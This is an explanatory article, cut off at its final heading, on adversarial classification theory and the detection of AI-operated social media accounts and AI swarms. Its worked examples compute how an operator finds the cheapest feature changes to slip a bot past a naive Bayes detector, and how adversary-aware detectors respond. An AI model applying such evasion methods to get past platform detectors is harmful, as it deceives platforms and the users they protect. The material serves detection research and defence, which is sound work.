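# Adversarial classification theory and the detection of AI-operated accounts

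## Detectors, AI-operated accounts and the naive Bayes classifier

Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers that someone has a reason to fool. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories by their measured properties. In most applications, such as classifying tumours, the items do not change in response to the classifier. Spammers, however, can drop a phrase once a filter starts to block it. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled this mathematically as a game between a spam filter and an opponent who disguises each message at the lowest cost.

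Social media platforms now face a similar opponent. A detector learns from examples which properties distinguish AI-operated accounts, and the people behind the accounts then change those properties. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes one such contest, on which X posted live updates for 24 hours in July 2026. Whether a theory written for email can predict how these detectors fail, and whether they recover, depends partly on which properties the detectors look for and how they weigh them.

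### What counts as an AI-operated account

An AI-operated account is a social media account where an AI model produces the posts or actions with little or no human involvement. The operator is the person or group that runs the account, usually along with many other accounts.

Older bots followed scripts to repost, copy and publish on a schedule, and networks of them gained attention by repetition. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, contrast these bots with malicious AI swarms, which are sets of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt in real time, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms. Detection of coordinated accounts generally relies on finding activity too similar to be independent. This exposes five hundred accounts that post the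 same sentence, but may miss accounts that word every post differently and keep irregular hours. AI-operated accounts also include simpler cases, such as a single account that answers strangers with text from a language model.

Many human users also write with AI. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts for signs of AI writing or editing, and they cite an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on that site. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a much lower estimate for Reddit, around 2.5% of posts between January 2022 and July 2024. On LinkedIn, at least, AI-written text is therefore weak evidence that no person runs the account. AI writing is also hard to measure in short posts, so Wu and colleagues left out those under 50 words, which give the AI-text detector too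 little to score.

Some cases fall in between. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) separates swarms from campaigns that people lead with the help of generative AI, and *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes "cyborg" accounts that alternate between human and AI operation. The word "bot" has no settled meaning either. Twitter (2020) defined a bot as an automated account, "nothing more or less", and said that it policed manipulation rather than automation as such. According to *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter’s bot problem?* (2022), Botometer, a widely used outside tool, counts any account that software at least partially controls as a bot. Because definitions differ, two detectors can disagree about an account and each be right by its own definition.

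### The evidence, and who has it

A feature is a measured property that a detector uses. Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, traces the main types of public features back to the earliest bot detectors, which used profiles, content, activity and networks. Platforms also use features from devices and logins.

| Type of feature | Examples | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
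| Profile | Account age, follower counts, picture, form of the username | Anyone |
| Content | Repeated wording, links, hashtags, signs of AI writing | Anyone, for public posts |
| Timing | Posts per day, reply speed, bursts of activity across accounts | Anyone, for public posts |
| Network | Who follows whom, tight clusters, rejected friend requests | Outsiders in part; the platform in full |
| Device and login | Device, IP address, other accounts that share them | The platform only |

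*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built for AI-operated accounts. To turn an account into features, the detector writes its history as a string of letters, using a different letter for original posts, reposts and replies. It then compresses the string with ordinary file-compression software. A repetitive history shrinks more than a varied one, so the compressed size measures regularity. TRACE-Bot also runs two AI-text detectors over all of the account's posts and records the average score, the spread and the share of high scores. Wang and colleagues treat these scores only as supporting evidence, because AI-text detectors make mistakes and operators can fool them.

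Facebook has much more data to work with. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen et al., 2021) describes a deployed system that computes more than 20,000 features per account, largely from the people, groups, devices and addresses connected to it. If a script registers a batch of fake accounts from one IP address, the system can use the other accounts from that address to help detect each one. An outside researcher who reads the same profiles can't tell that they share an address.

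Researchers outside the platform also study a filtered population, because the fake accounts they can collect are mostly those that have already got past the platform's own detector. Facebook blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day and detects millions more, often within minutes, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

Twitter called outside tools that rely on public account information "extremely limited". The technical point is sound, but the company had an interest in low bot counts, and nobody outside it could check its figures. In 2017 Twitter had declined to describe its internal signals, saying that people would use them to get around its safeguards.

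Public data do support some inferences that a single profile cannot. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes detection at the level of the account, the content and the campaign, and outsiders can work at all three. For example, Grimme pooled AI-text scores for individual messages across users, time windows and topics in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (2026). The method recovered artificial campaigns that Grimme had planted in real data. It also detected growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts from the 2024 US presidential election.

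### How naive Bayes adds up the evidence

Naive Bayes is among the simplest ways to combine features into a verdict, and it is the classifier in the 2004 game. It starts from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability that an account is malicious, given its features x, to quantities that one can count in labelled examples:

P(malicious | x) = P(x | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(x)

The same rule holds for innocent accounts. Dividing one by the other removes P(x) and leaves a statement about odds:

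odds after seeing x = odds before × P(x | malicious) / P(x | innocent)

The last fraction is the difficulty. With 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion possible combinations, and no training set contains enough accounts to count how often each occurs. Naive Bayes gets round this with an assumption: within each class, every feature is independent of the others. The probability of a combination is then the product of the separate probabilities, and each of those takes only a simple count. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

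score = log(odds before) + the sum, over all features, of log[P(feature value | malicious) / P(feature value | innocent)]

Each term in the sum is the log-odds of one feature value. It is positive if the value is more common among malicious accounts and negative if it is more common among innocent ones. The example below shows a detector with three features, using invented percentages and natural logarithms.

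| Feature | Malicious accounts that have it | Innocent accounts that have it | Log-odds if present | Log-odds if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies within ten seconds | 60% | 4% | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| Repeats its own wording | 50% | 10% | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Under three months old | 30% | 10% | +1.1 | −0.3 |

Suppose 5% of accounts are malicious. The odds before any evidence are 1 to 19, with a logarithm of −2.9. An account with all three features scores −2.9 + 2.7 + 1.6 + 1.1 = 2.5, which corresponds to a 92% probability of being malicious. If the same account replied slowly, its score would be −1.1 and the probability 25%. Changing the reply speed moves the score by 3.6 whatever the other features are. An operator who knew the table could therefore work out how much each change would lower the score.

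The detector flags an account when its score exceeds a threshold. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the right threshold is zero, where the two classes are equally probable. If wrongly suspending a person is as bad as missing nine malicious accounts, the detector should flag an account only when the probability that it is malicious exceeds 90%, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2.

The independence assumption is almost always false. For example, one piece of software may cause both the fast replies and the repeated wording. The second feature then adds little information, but naive Bayes still adds the full 1.6 to the score. This tends to push its probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Its verdicts are often still correct, because a correct verdict only requires the score to fall on the right side of the threshold.

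### What current detectors use instead

Few current bot detectors use naive Bayes. Ferrara describes a progression from hand-written rules to machine learning on chosen features, then to neural networks, graph networks (which learn from the connections between accounts) and language models. Facebook's system condenses its features with a neural network, then computes the final score with an ensemble of decision trees.

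The newer designs can be far more accurate. Wang and colleagues compared several on data from fox8, a network of AI-operated Twitter accounts that the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* describes. Half the accounts in the data were bots, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A rule-based detector flagged almost every account and was right 54% of the time. A detector built on a language model reached 90%, the best graph network 98.0% and TRACE-Bot 98.5%.

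A sum of log-odds is still a useful model of such systems, because much of the evidence is additive. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) trained several classifiers on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. One was logistic regression, which also computes a weighted sum but reduces double counting by fitting all the weights together. Another was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that can respond to combinations of features. Katyal scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot receives a higher score than a randomly chosen person. With features such as account age and follower counts, logistic regression reached 0.951 and the random forest 0.977.

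The approximation was worse for features of the text, where the figures were 0.719 and 0.830. The average bot in the corpus also dates from about 2014, so these were probably scripted accounts. In a forest or a neural network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the others, so an operator cannot use a table to look up how much a given change would help. As with naive Bayes, though, some features carry more weight than others, some are easier to change, and an account passes once its score falls below the threshold.

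### Errors and the base rate

A false positive is an innocent account that the detector flags, and a false negative is a malicious account that it misses. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are malicious. It has a large effect on how reliable a flag is.

If 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people will flag 450 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 people. Just under half of its 925 flags will be right. If only 1% of the accounts were bots, about 15% of its flags would be right.

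A rate of 5% is realistic for fake accounts in general. Meta (2026) estimated that they made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. A fake account doesn't have to involve an AI model, so the rate for AI-operated accounts may be lower.

Published accuracy figures need the same correction. On the fox8 data, 98% of TRACE-Bot's flags were right. The reported results are consistent with a test of 228 bots and 228 people in which TRACE-Bot missed three bots and wrongly flagged four people. If 5% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, about 75% of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough because the false positive rate is based on only four wrongly flagged people.

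Badly chosen features produce more false positives. Xu and colleagues report that an experimental spam detector at Facebook used whether an account had posted a link as a feature. Spammers post links much more often than other users, so this feature dominated, and the detector classified almost everyone who posted a link as abusive. Twitter gave similar examples from outside tools. Twitter may have assigned a username full of digits at sign-up, an account without a photograph may belong to a dissident, and a person who tweets 100 times a day about the Super Bowl may be a football fan.

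A false positive can mean that a person loses their account. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. Meta reported in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that its enforcement precision, the share of its actions that were correct, averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures cover enforcement in general, not only bot detection. The harm from false positives limits how far a platform can lower its threshold to catch disguised accounts.

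### Distribution shift and deliberate evasion

Detectors tend to become less accurate over time. Distribution shift is any change in the data that makes a trained detector less accurate, whether or not anyone was trying to evade it. Deliberate evasion is the special case in which operators change their accounts because of the detector. The 2004 theory is about evasion, so a decline in accuracy supports it only if operators were reacting to the detector.

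Ordinary users can cause a shift without meaning to. Wu and colleagues found much higher AI-writing scores in recent LinkedIn posts than in posts from 2012 to 2022. A detector that had learned to treat AI writing as a sign of a malicious account would flag many more innocent people as a result. Operators can also cause a shift by accident if they switch to a newer language model because it is cheaper and it happens to repeat itself less.

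Standard tests often miss the problem. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that randomly dividing accounts between training and testing inflates benchmark performance, and it recommends training on older data and testing on newer data. Wang and colleagues divided the fox8 data at random, so their 98.5% applies to accounts from the same collection as the training data. Splitting the data by time would give a more realistic figure, but it would not separate the effect of evasion from the effects of other changes.

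Timing is better evidence of evasion. Before the system that Xu and colleagues describe, Facebook had reported that adversaries sometimes adapted to new detection systems within hours, which is too fast for a general drift in how people post. Evasion is also the likelier explanation if operators change the features that a detector relies on and leave comparable ones alone. But those features can change for other reasons. On LinkedIn, posts with more signs of AI writing contained fewer links than the same author's other posts, and those authors had no spam filter to evade. A spammer who started using AI only to write more engaging posts might drop the links too, and so unintentionally evade a detector that relied on them.

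## The adversarial classification game and its five predictions

Evasion is easier to recognise if we can predict which features operators will change and when they will stop. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues worked this out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) from what each side stands to gain and lose. Little of the mathematics is specific to email, and the example below applies it to social media accounts.

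### What each side wants

The game has two players, the platform and the operator. The operator can change the features of a malicious account from x to another combination x′ before the platform's detector measures them.

The platform receives a payoff, U_C, that depends on the label and the truth. It is positive for a correct label and negative for an error. The platform may also have to pay to measure a feature. The operator's payoff, U_A, is positive when a malicious account passes as innocent, normally negative when the detector catches one, and zero for innocent accounts. Out of this the operator pays W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. Each player tries to maximise an average over all accounts:

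platform: average of [U_C(label, truth) − cost of measuring the features]

operator: average of [U_A(label, truth) − W(x, x′)]

The value of passing is how much more the operator gets from a malicious account that passes than from one the detector catches.

These payoffs are not zero-sum, because one side's gain is not always the other's loss. A false ban hurts the platform but earns the operator nothing, and money the operator spends on disguise does not go to the platform. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) cited the 2004 paper as an example of a zero-sum game, but the utilities in the 2004 paper do not fit that description.

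The usual way to solve a game is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a special case, where each disguise either costs one unit or is impossible. In general, they found the search intractable. Four yes-or-no features give 16 possible accounts and 65,536 possible detectors, and the number of detectors grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They therefore let the players move in turn. The platform trains a detector as if nobody will react to it, the operator finds the best disguise against that detector, and the platform then finds the best detector against those disguises. Most of the paper concerns this single round.

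### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, 10% of accounts are bots, and the detector is a naive Bayes classifier with four features. The platform's payoff is 1 for a correct label, −1 for a missed bot and −10 for a false ban.

If an account is a bot with probability p, flagging it is worth p − 10(1 − p) on average, and letting it pass is worth (1 − p) − p. Flagging is better when 2p exceeds 11(1 − p), so the odds that the account is a bot must exceed 5.5 to 1. The threshold for the score is the natural logarithm of 5.5, or 1.70.

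| Feature | Bots that have it | People who have it | Log-odds if present | Fall in score if removed | Cost of removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: instant replies | 60% | 5% | 2.48 | 3.35 | 3 |
| B: posting round the clock | 50% | 10% | 1.61 | 2.20 | 2 |
| C: repeated wording | 70% | 10% | 1.95 | 3.04 | 6 |
| D: no established followers | 80% | 20% | 1.39 | 2.77 | 10 |

The fall in score includes the negative log-odds of the feature's absence. For instant replies, the account loses 2.48 for the missing feature and another 0.86 for its absence, a total of 3.35 when calculated from unrounded figures.

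The odds before any evidence are 1 to 9, with a logarithm of −2.20. A bot with all four features therefore scores −2.20 + 2.48 + 1.61 + 1.95 + 1.39 = 5.23. This is 3.52 above the threshold, a distance Dalvi and colleagues call the gap. To pass, the operator has to remove enough features to lower the score by at least 3.52.

### Finding the cheapest disguise

The operator's problem is now an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each possible change has a variable that equals 1 if the operator makes the change and 0 otherwise:

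minimise the total cost of the changes

subject to: total fall in score ≥ gap, with at most one new value per feature

This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to get the most value within a weight limit. Here the operator wants to lower the score enough while spending as little money as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Dalvi and colleagues addressed this by rounding the log-odds to a grid, which allows dynamic programming, a method that solves small versions of the problem first and builds the full answer from them.

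Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w using only the first i features. For each feature the operator either leaves it alone, at a cost of F(i − 1, w), or changes it, pays for the change, and has less left to cover with the remaining features. F(i, w) is the cheaper of the two. In the example:

- With A alone, the operator cannot cover 3.52, because A contributes only 3.35.
- With A and B, removing B costs 2 and leaves 1.32 to cover, which removing A does for 3. The total is 5.
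- Adding C to the choice does not help. Removing it costs 6 and leaves 0.48, which removing B covers for 2, making 8.
- Adding D does not help either. Removing it costs 10 before anything else.

Removing A and B is therefore the disguise with the lowest total, 5. The same recursion works for hundreds of features, and its running time grows with the size of the gap on the grid times the total number of feature values.

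The operator then disguises the account only if the cheapest disguise costs less than the value of passing. If passing is worth 4 and the cheapest disguise costs 5, the operator leaves the bot as it is and the detector catches it.

Some accounts can be ruled out without checking every combination of changes. No combination is worthwhile if the account's score exceeds the threshold by more than the value of passing multiplied by the largest fall in score per unit of cost that any change offers. In the table, change A offers the largest, at 1.12. If passing is worth 4, any bot more than about 4.5 above the threshold would have to stay as it is.

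Bots with only three of the four features all score above the threshold, but they start nearer to it, and each can pass after one change that costs 2 or 3. The detector would catch 562 of 1,000 bots if no operators reacted. Once operators apply the rule, it catches 168, all of which have all four features.

### What happens when AI makes one feature cheap

Removing repeated wording (C) cost 6 because somebody had to write new posts. Suppose that a language model cuts this cost to 0.5. The operator can now remove C, which leaves 0.48 of the gap, and close the rest by removing B for 2. The total cost of 2.5 is less than the value of passing, so the bot with all four features passes too, with a new score of −0.01.

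Every bot that the detector used to catch is now worth disguising, so the number caught falls to zero. Using the detector is then worse than having none, because it still flags about 38 in every 9,000 innocent accounts, which have not changed.

The operator hasn't had to slow the bot's replies, even though instant replies were the most informative feature and had the largest effect on the score. The detector classifies accounts by their total score, so it failed when just one other feature became easier to change.

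### The adversary-aware detector

To the platform, which can only use the features it still observes, a disguised bot with instant replies and no established followers, but neither of the other features, looks like a rare kind of innocent account. The unaware detector compares how often people and undisguised bots show this combination, while the adversary-aware detector estimates how often bots would show it after disguise.

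In Bayes' rule, disguise alters only one quantity, P(x′ | malicious). The base rate stays the same, and so does the distribution of innocent accounts. Dalvi and colleagues replace the altered probability with a sum:

P_A(x′ | malicious) = sum of P(x | malicious) over every x that the operator would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the operator would leave such an account unchanged, either because it already passes or because no disguise is worthwhile. To calculate the sum, the platform solves the operator's problem for each candidate x and checks whether the solution is x′.

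Four kinds of bot end up with A and D only:

| Original features | Share of all bots | Operator's cheapest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.168 | Remove B and C |
| A, C, D | 0.168 | Remove C |
| A, B, D | 0.072 | Remove B |
| A, D | 0.072 | None needed |

They add up to 0.48. The corresponding figure for people is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0081. Multiplying the ratio of 0.48 to 0.0081 by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of 6.6, above the required 5.5, so the detector flags the account. The unaware detector used 0.072 in place of 0.48 and got odds of about 1.

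Checking every possible original would take too long with many features. Dalvi and colleagues showed that if x′ is the cheapest disguise for some bot, it is also the cheapest disguise for a bot that has already made some of the same changes. The platform can therefore test changes one at a time and combine only those that lead to x′. In their experiments, it was mostly enough to count the originals one change away from x′. That shortcut would fail here because it leaves out the bots with all four features, which reduces the odds to 4.3.

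### Why retraining is different

Retraining means fitting the detector again on newer labelled data, so the platform has to wait until someone has identified a set of disguised bots before it can count their features. The adversary-aware detector uses only the original training data and a model of what the operator would do, so in principle the platform can deploy it before the first disguised account appears.

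Retraining also has a statistical problem in this example. Suppose the platform obtains correct labels for all the disguised bots and trains naive Bayes on them. The share of bots posting round the clock has fallen from 50% to 26%, and the share repeating wording has fallen from 70% to 21%. The new detector gives an account with A and D odds of only 3.85, still short of 5.5. Nearly half of all bots now share this exact combination, but naive Bayes misses it because it counts each feature separately. A more flexible classifier, trained on enough examples, could learn the combination and match the adversary-aware detector.

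| Detector and situation | Bots caught, of 1,000 | People wrongly flagged, of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware, no disguises | 562 | 38 |
| Unaware, disguises at the original costs | 168 | 38 |
| Unaware, after C becomes cheap | 0 | 38 |
| Naive Bayes retrained on disguised bots | 0 | 17 |
| Adversary-aware | 480 | 73 |

The adversary-aware detector recovers most of the lost performance, though it flags almost twice as many people as the original did. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, give two practical reasons why repeated retraining is a weak defence: operators evade quickly, and labelling enough new examples is expensive. They propose a hybrid in which the platform trains a detector, computes how each known malicious example would evade it, adds the disguised versions to the training data and trains again, until no new disguises appear. In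 their experiments this usually took between 5 and 20 rounds. The method still retrains the detector repeatedly, but like the 2004 detector it relies on a model of the opponent.

### When false bans cost more

Now suppose the platform loses 100 instead of 10 from a false ban. It should then flag an account only at odds above 50.5, so the threshold rises to 3.92 and the gap for a bot with all four features shrinks to 1.31. The bot can defeat the unaware detector by removing C alone, for 0.5. Even at the old prices, it could have passed by removing B for 2.

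This time the adversary-aware detector fails to catch the disguised bots. Bots with A, B and D but no repeated wording now make up 24% of all bots, while only 0.09% of people show the same pattern. The resulting odds of 29.6 that such an account is a bot are strong evidence, but they fall short of the 50.5 needed to justify a ban. The platform would be right to suspect the account but, given the penalty for a false ban, should leave it alone. A high penalty therefore helps the operator both by making disguise easier and by preventing the platform from acting on well-founded suspicions.

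### Five predictions

The model leads to five predictions about detectors that face operators who adapt.

1. Collapse. An unaware detector loses much of its ability to catch malicious accounts once operators react, even if it was accurate in testing. The size of the loss depends on how many accounts have a disguise cheaper than the value of passing. A detector that relies on features nobody can afford to change should hold up.

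2. Cheapest features first. Operators change the features that buy the largest fall in score per unit of cost. A cheap feature that the detector ignores should stay as it is, and so should an informative one that is expensive to change. The order is only approximate when each change is large. In the example, A is a slightly better bargain than B, but the operator removes B because it is cheaper and closes the remaining gap.

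3. A stopping point. Operators stop once the account passes, and do not start if the disguise would cost more than it earns. Expensive giveaways should therefore survive on disguised accounts, as instant replies did above. If no affordable disguise exists, operators should leave their accounts exposed. Anything that lowers the cost of a change moves the stopping point, and so does anything that raises the value of passing.

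4. Recovery. An adversary-aware detector regains part of what the unaware one lost, without waiting for labelled examples of the new disguises. The prediction fails if the disguise is too common among real people or if false bans are too costly. A platform that recovers by collecting new labels and retraining is not evidence for this prediction, since retraining can sometimes work without any model of the operator.

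5. Cycling. If both sides keep responding to each other's last move, they do not necessarily settle down. Features that operators had dropped come back after the platform stops penalising them. Such a return would be hard to explain by ordinary drift.

Cycling already appears in the example. The adversary-aware detector is built on the assumption that any bot with all four features would have disguised itself, so it assigns zero probability to an undisguised bot and lets it pass. An operator who noticed this would stop disguising bots. The platform's best response would then be the original detector, and the cycle would repeat. Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar alternation between two levels of performance when they simulated repeated play.

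A sensible platform would keep both rules and flag accounts that fail either one. That closes the loophole but wrongly flags 111 people instead of 73. Even then, a bot with all four features could remove A and C for 3.5 and pass with only B and D. If every bot chose its cheapest way past the two rules, the odds for an account with only B and D would be about 2.6. The platform would lose more than it gained by flagging such an account, because too many real people also post round the clock without established followers.

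### What the model assumes

The predictions depend on several simplifications. Dalvi and colleagues state some of them outright, and the others follow from how they set up the game.

| Assumption | How real platforms can differ |
|---|---|
| Each side knows the other's costs, payoffs and methods | Platforms hide their features, and operators hide their budgets |
| Training labels are clean | Bots that nobody has caught sit in the data as people |
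| The set of features is fixed | A platform can begin to measure something new |
| Innocent accounts do not change | People take up AI writing, or alter their habits to avoid a ban |
| There is one operator | Many operators have different costs and aims |
| Decisions have no memory | A ban today can expose a linked account tomorrow |
| The platform can only label accounts | It can also limit their reach or ask for proof of identity |

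The 2004 model also assumes that the operator plans against the unaware detector, while the platform plans against the operator. The platform therefore adapts last, and the recovery depends on this. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, make the same criticism, noting that each player in the earlier game can adapt only once.

### Which later theories relax which assumptions

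Shared knowledge is probably the least realistic assumption, and Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, drop it with a method called adversarial risk analysis. The platform describes its uncertainty about the operator's costs and beliefs with probability distributions. It then draws many possible operators at random, finds the best disguise for each and counts how often a given x becomes x′. These frequencies become weights in the 2004 detector's sum, which counted each original either fully or not at all. In the worked example, if the platform is unsure only about the bots that begin with all four features, it should still flag an account with A and D only if it thinks at least 53% of those bots would choose that disguise.

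*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) goes further in one respect by assuming that the platform knows neither the agents' original features nor the costs of changing them, which can differ from one agent to the next. The platform has to learn from how agents respond to its classifiers. According to *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), such learning is inherently limited because the platform observes behaviour only under the detector it has deployed, and cannot always infer what the same accounts would have done under another. Li and Vorobeychik relax the assumption of a single operator by treating each malicious training example as a separate adversary with its own preferred behaviour. They also allow for features that an adversary can easily swap for one another, such as synonyms.

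Innocent accounts can also respond to a classifier. In strategic classification, the theory that Hardt and colleagues introduced, anyone whom the classifier judges may change their features at a cost. Their standard example is a school that admits students partly by the number of books in the household, which parents can buy. Each person changes only if the cost is less than the gain from acceptance, so the stopping point from 2004 still applies, but now to everyone being classified. On a social platform, a person with unusual habits might also change them to look ordinary, and a detector that learned only from bots' reactions would misjudge the result. The platform therefore chooses its classifier with everyone's reactions in mind and publishes it before they respond. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for costs with a simple structure, and showed that the general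 problem is NP-hard.

#### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other responds. Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the spam filter the leader, so its designer has to anticipate the spammer's response instead of starting with a detector that doesn't account for an adversary. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, let the adversary lead. They argue that the cycle can end because the adversary loses profit by altering its items further and the defender loses by flagging more innocent items.

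In their simulation, a modest cost removed nearly all of the adversary's benefit from disguise. An unaltered malicious item that passed was worth 1. When alterations were free, the adversary could raise its average gain from 0.19 to 0.50. When each unit of alteration took 0.2 off the profit, the best it could find was 0.20. These figures come from artificial data with six features and assume that the two kinds of error are equally serious, but they support the general point that a modest cost can deter most disguise, and that a technology that removes the cost can bring disguise back.

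Which side leads may depend on how quickly each side adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with spam filtering. Spammers can tailor their messages to a filter that stays in place for months. But if the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, tailoring is pointless because the filter will be replaced before most of the messages arrive. The spammers then have to choose messages that will do well after the filter has responded. An operator with AI tools might adapt much faster than once a week, which would take this advantage away from the platform.

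#### Randomising, and retraining until nothing changes

A fixed detector is usually a mistake when neither side moves first. Dritsoula and colleagues study a game in which both sides choose at once, with fraudulent Twitter accounts among their examples. In most cases of interest, no pair of fixed strategies is stable, because an attacker who knew the exact rule would evade it completely and a defender who knew the exact disguise would always catch it. The same logic explains the cycling in the 2004 model. In the stable solution, the defender chooses its threshold at random from a calculated range, and the attacker imitates only the kinds of normal behaviour that benefit it most. Dritsoula and colleagues also use the model to calculate when a new sensor is worth its price, which relaxes the assumption that features are fixed.

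Their attacker keeps the reward of an attack even if the defender detects it. They acknowledge that this assumption does not suit email, where a message in the spam folder earns nothing. It suits social media better, since an account can reach many people before the platform suspends it.

Randomising between classifiers is not always the defender's best policy. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, consider a defender who can switch between two classifiers and an attacker who learns from their outputs. The best policy was generally either to use each classifier half the time or to always use the more accurate one. The even split worked best against targeted attacks, and the single classifier tended to work best against indiscriminate ones. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*,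 identify narrower conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, without randomisation, when both sides move simultaneously, and give algorithms that find it.

Performative prediction is the most general of these theories. It covers any model whose deployment changes the data it later has to predict, whether or not anyone is trying to deceive it. For example, a forecast that a road will be empty can attract enough drivers to fill it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population reacts weakly enough and the loss function, which measures the model's errors, is well behaved. A model is stable if it is already the best fit to the data that results from its use. It may still not be the best model available, because another model might lead to data that is easier to predict.

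Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, measure the strength of the reaction on a scale where retraining always converges below 1 but can fail at 1. Just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. The prediction of cycling therefore depends on how strongly operators react. A platform may be able to reach a stable detector by retraining if operators adjust a little after each update, but may not if they all switch disguise at once.

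The basic version of this theory still assumes that the population has no memory and responds to each model as though it were the first (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). The paper also describes a version with memory, in which the response can depend on what came before. This is closer to how an operator behaves when keeping a disguise that worked last month.

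Two recent papers examine other assumptions. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) lets the decision-maker withhold judgement instead of assigning one of the two labels, and finds that decision-makers tend to do so more when people behave strategically. This could help in the case above where the odds were 29.6 and the platform needed 50.5, since a platform might ask for verification instead of choosing between a ban and a pass. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions whether people choose the best response, citing evidence that human manipulation departs substantially from the rational ideal. Operators who misjudge their costs or copy one another would make the second and third predictions less exact, even if the rest of the model held.

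## Email spam: the 2004 experiments and how spammers behaved

Dalvi and colleagues tested their model on email, with a spam filter as the detector and a simulated spammer as the operator. They used two datasets. Ling-Spam contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. Email-Data contains 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages.

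### Three ways to disguise a message

In one version of the experiment, the spammer could only add words, with a penalty of 1 for each. This represents someone who pads the sales pitch with unrelated vocabulary but won't change it. Another version also allowed only additions, but the penalty was 0.1 per character, which favored short words. In the last version, the spammer could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, with a penalty of 1 per replacement. Getting a message past the filter was worth 20, so the spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters or substitute up to 20 synonyms before the penalties exceeded the gain.

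The filter's payoffs were the same as in the worked example with bots, except that the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam got through.

| Filter and disguise | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no disguise | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Naive Bayes, added words | 481 | 481 | 481 |
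| Adversary-aware, added words | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Naive Bayes, added characters | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Adversary-aware, added characters | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 | 196 | 229 |

Naive Bayes caught about four in five spam messages before the spammer reacted, but adding words got every message past it. Substituting synonyms worked less well because most words have few of them. At the lowest penalty, naive Bayes still caught 73 messages for which no disguise was worthwhile to the spammer. On Email-Data, where more than half the messages were spam, the filter lost more from missed spam than it gained from correct labels.

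The adversary-aware filter recovered everything that naive Bayes had lost to added words, and more than three-quarters of what it had lost to synonyms at the lowest penalty. Naive Bayes also blocked one or two legitimate messages in each test, while the adversary-aware filter blocked only one in all, in a synonym test. Its design assumes that spammers disguise their messages, so it let through some legitimate messages that resembled undisguised spam. The same assumption created the loophole for undisguised bots in the worked example above.

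These results show how well the method works when its assumptions hold. The simulated spammer had exactly the costs and strategy the filter was designed for, which no real spammer would. To test a change unrelated to evasion, Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data. Performance was only marginally worse than after training on Email-Data itself, so the change of subject matter did far less harm than 20 well-chosen words had done.

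### Why the same words come back

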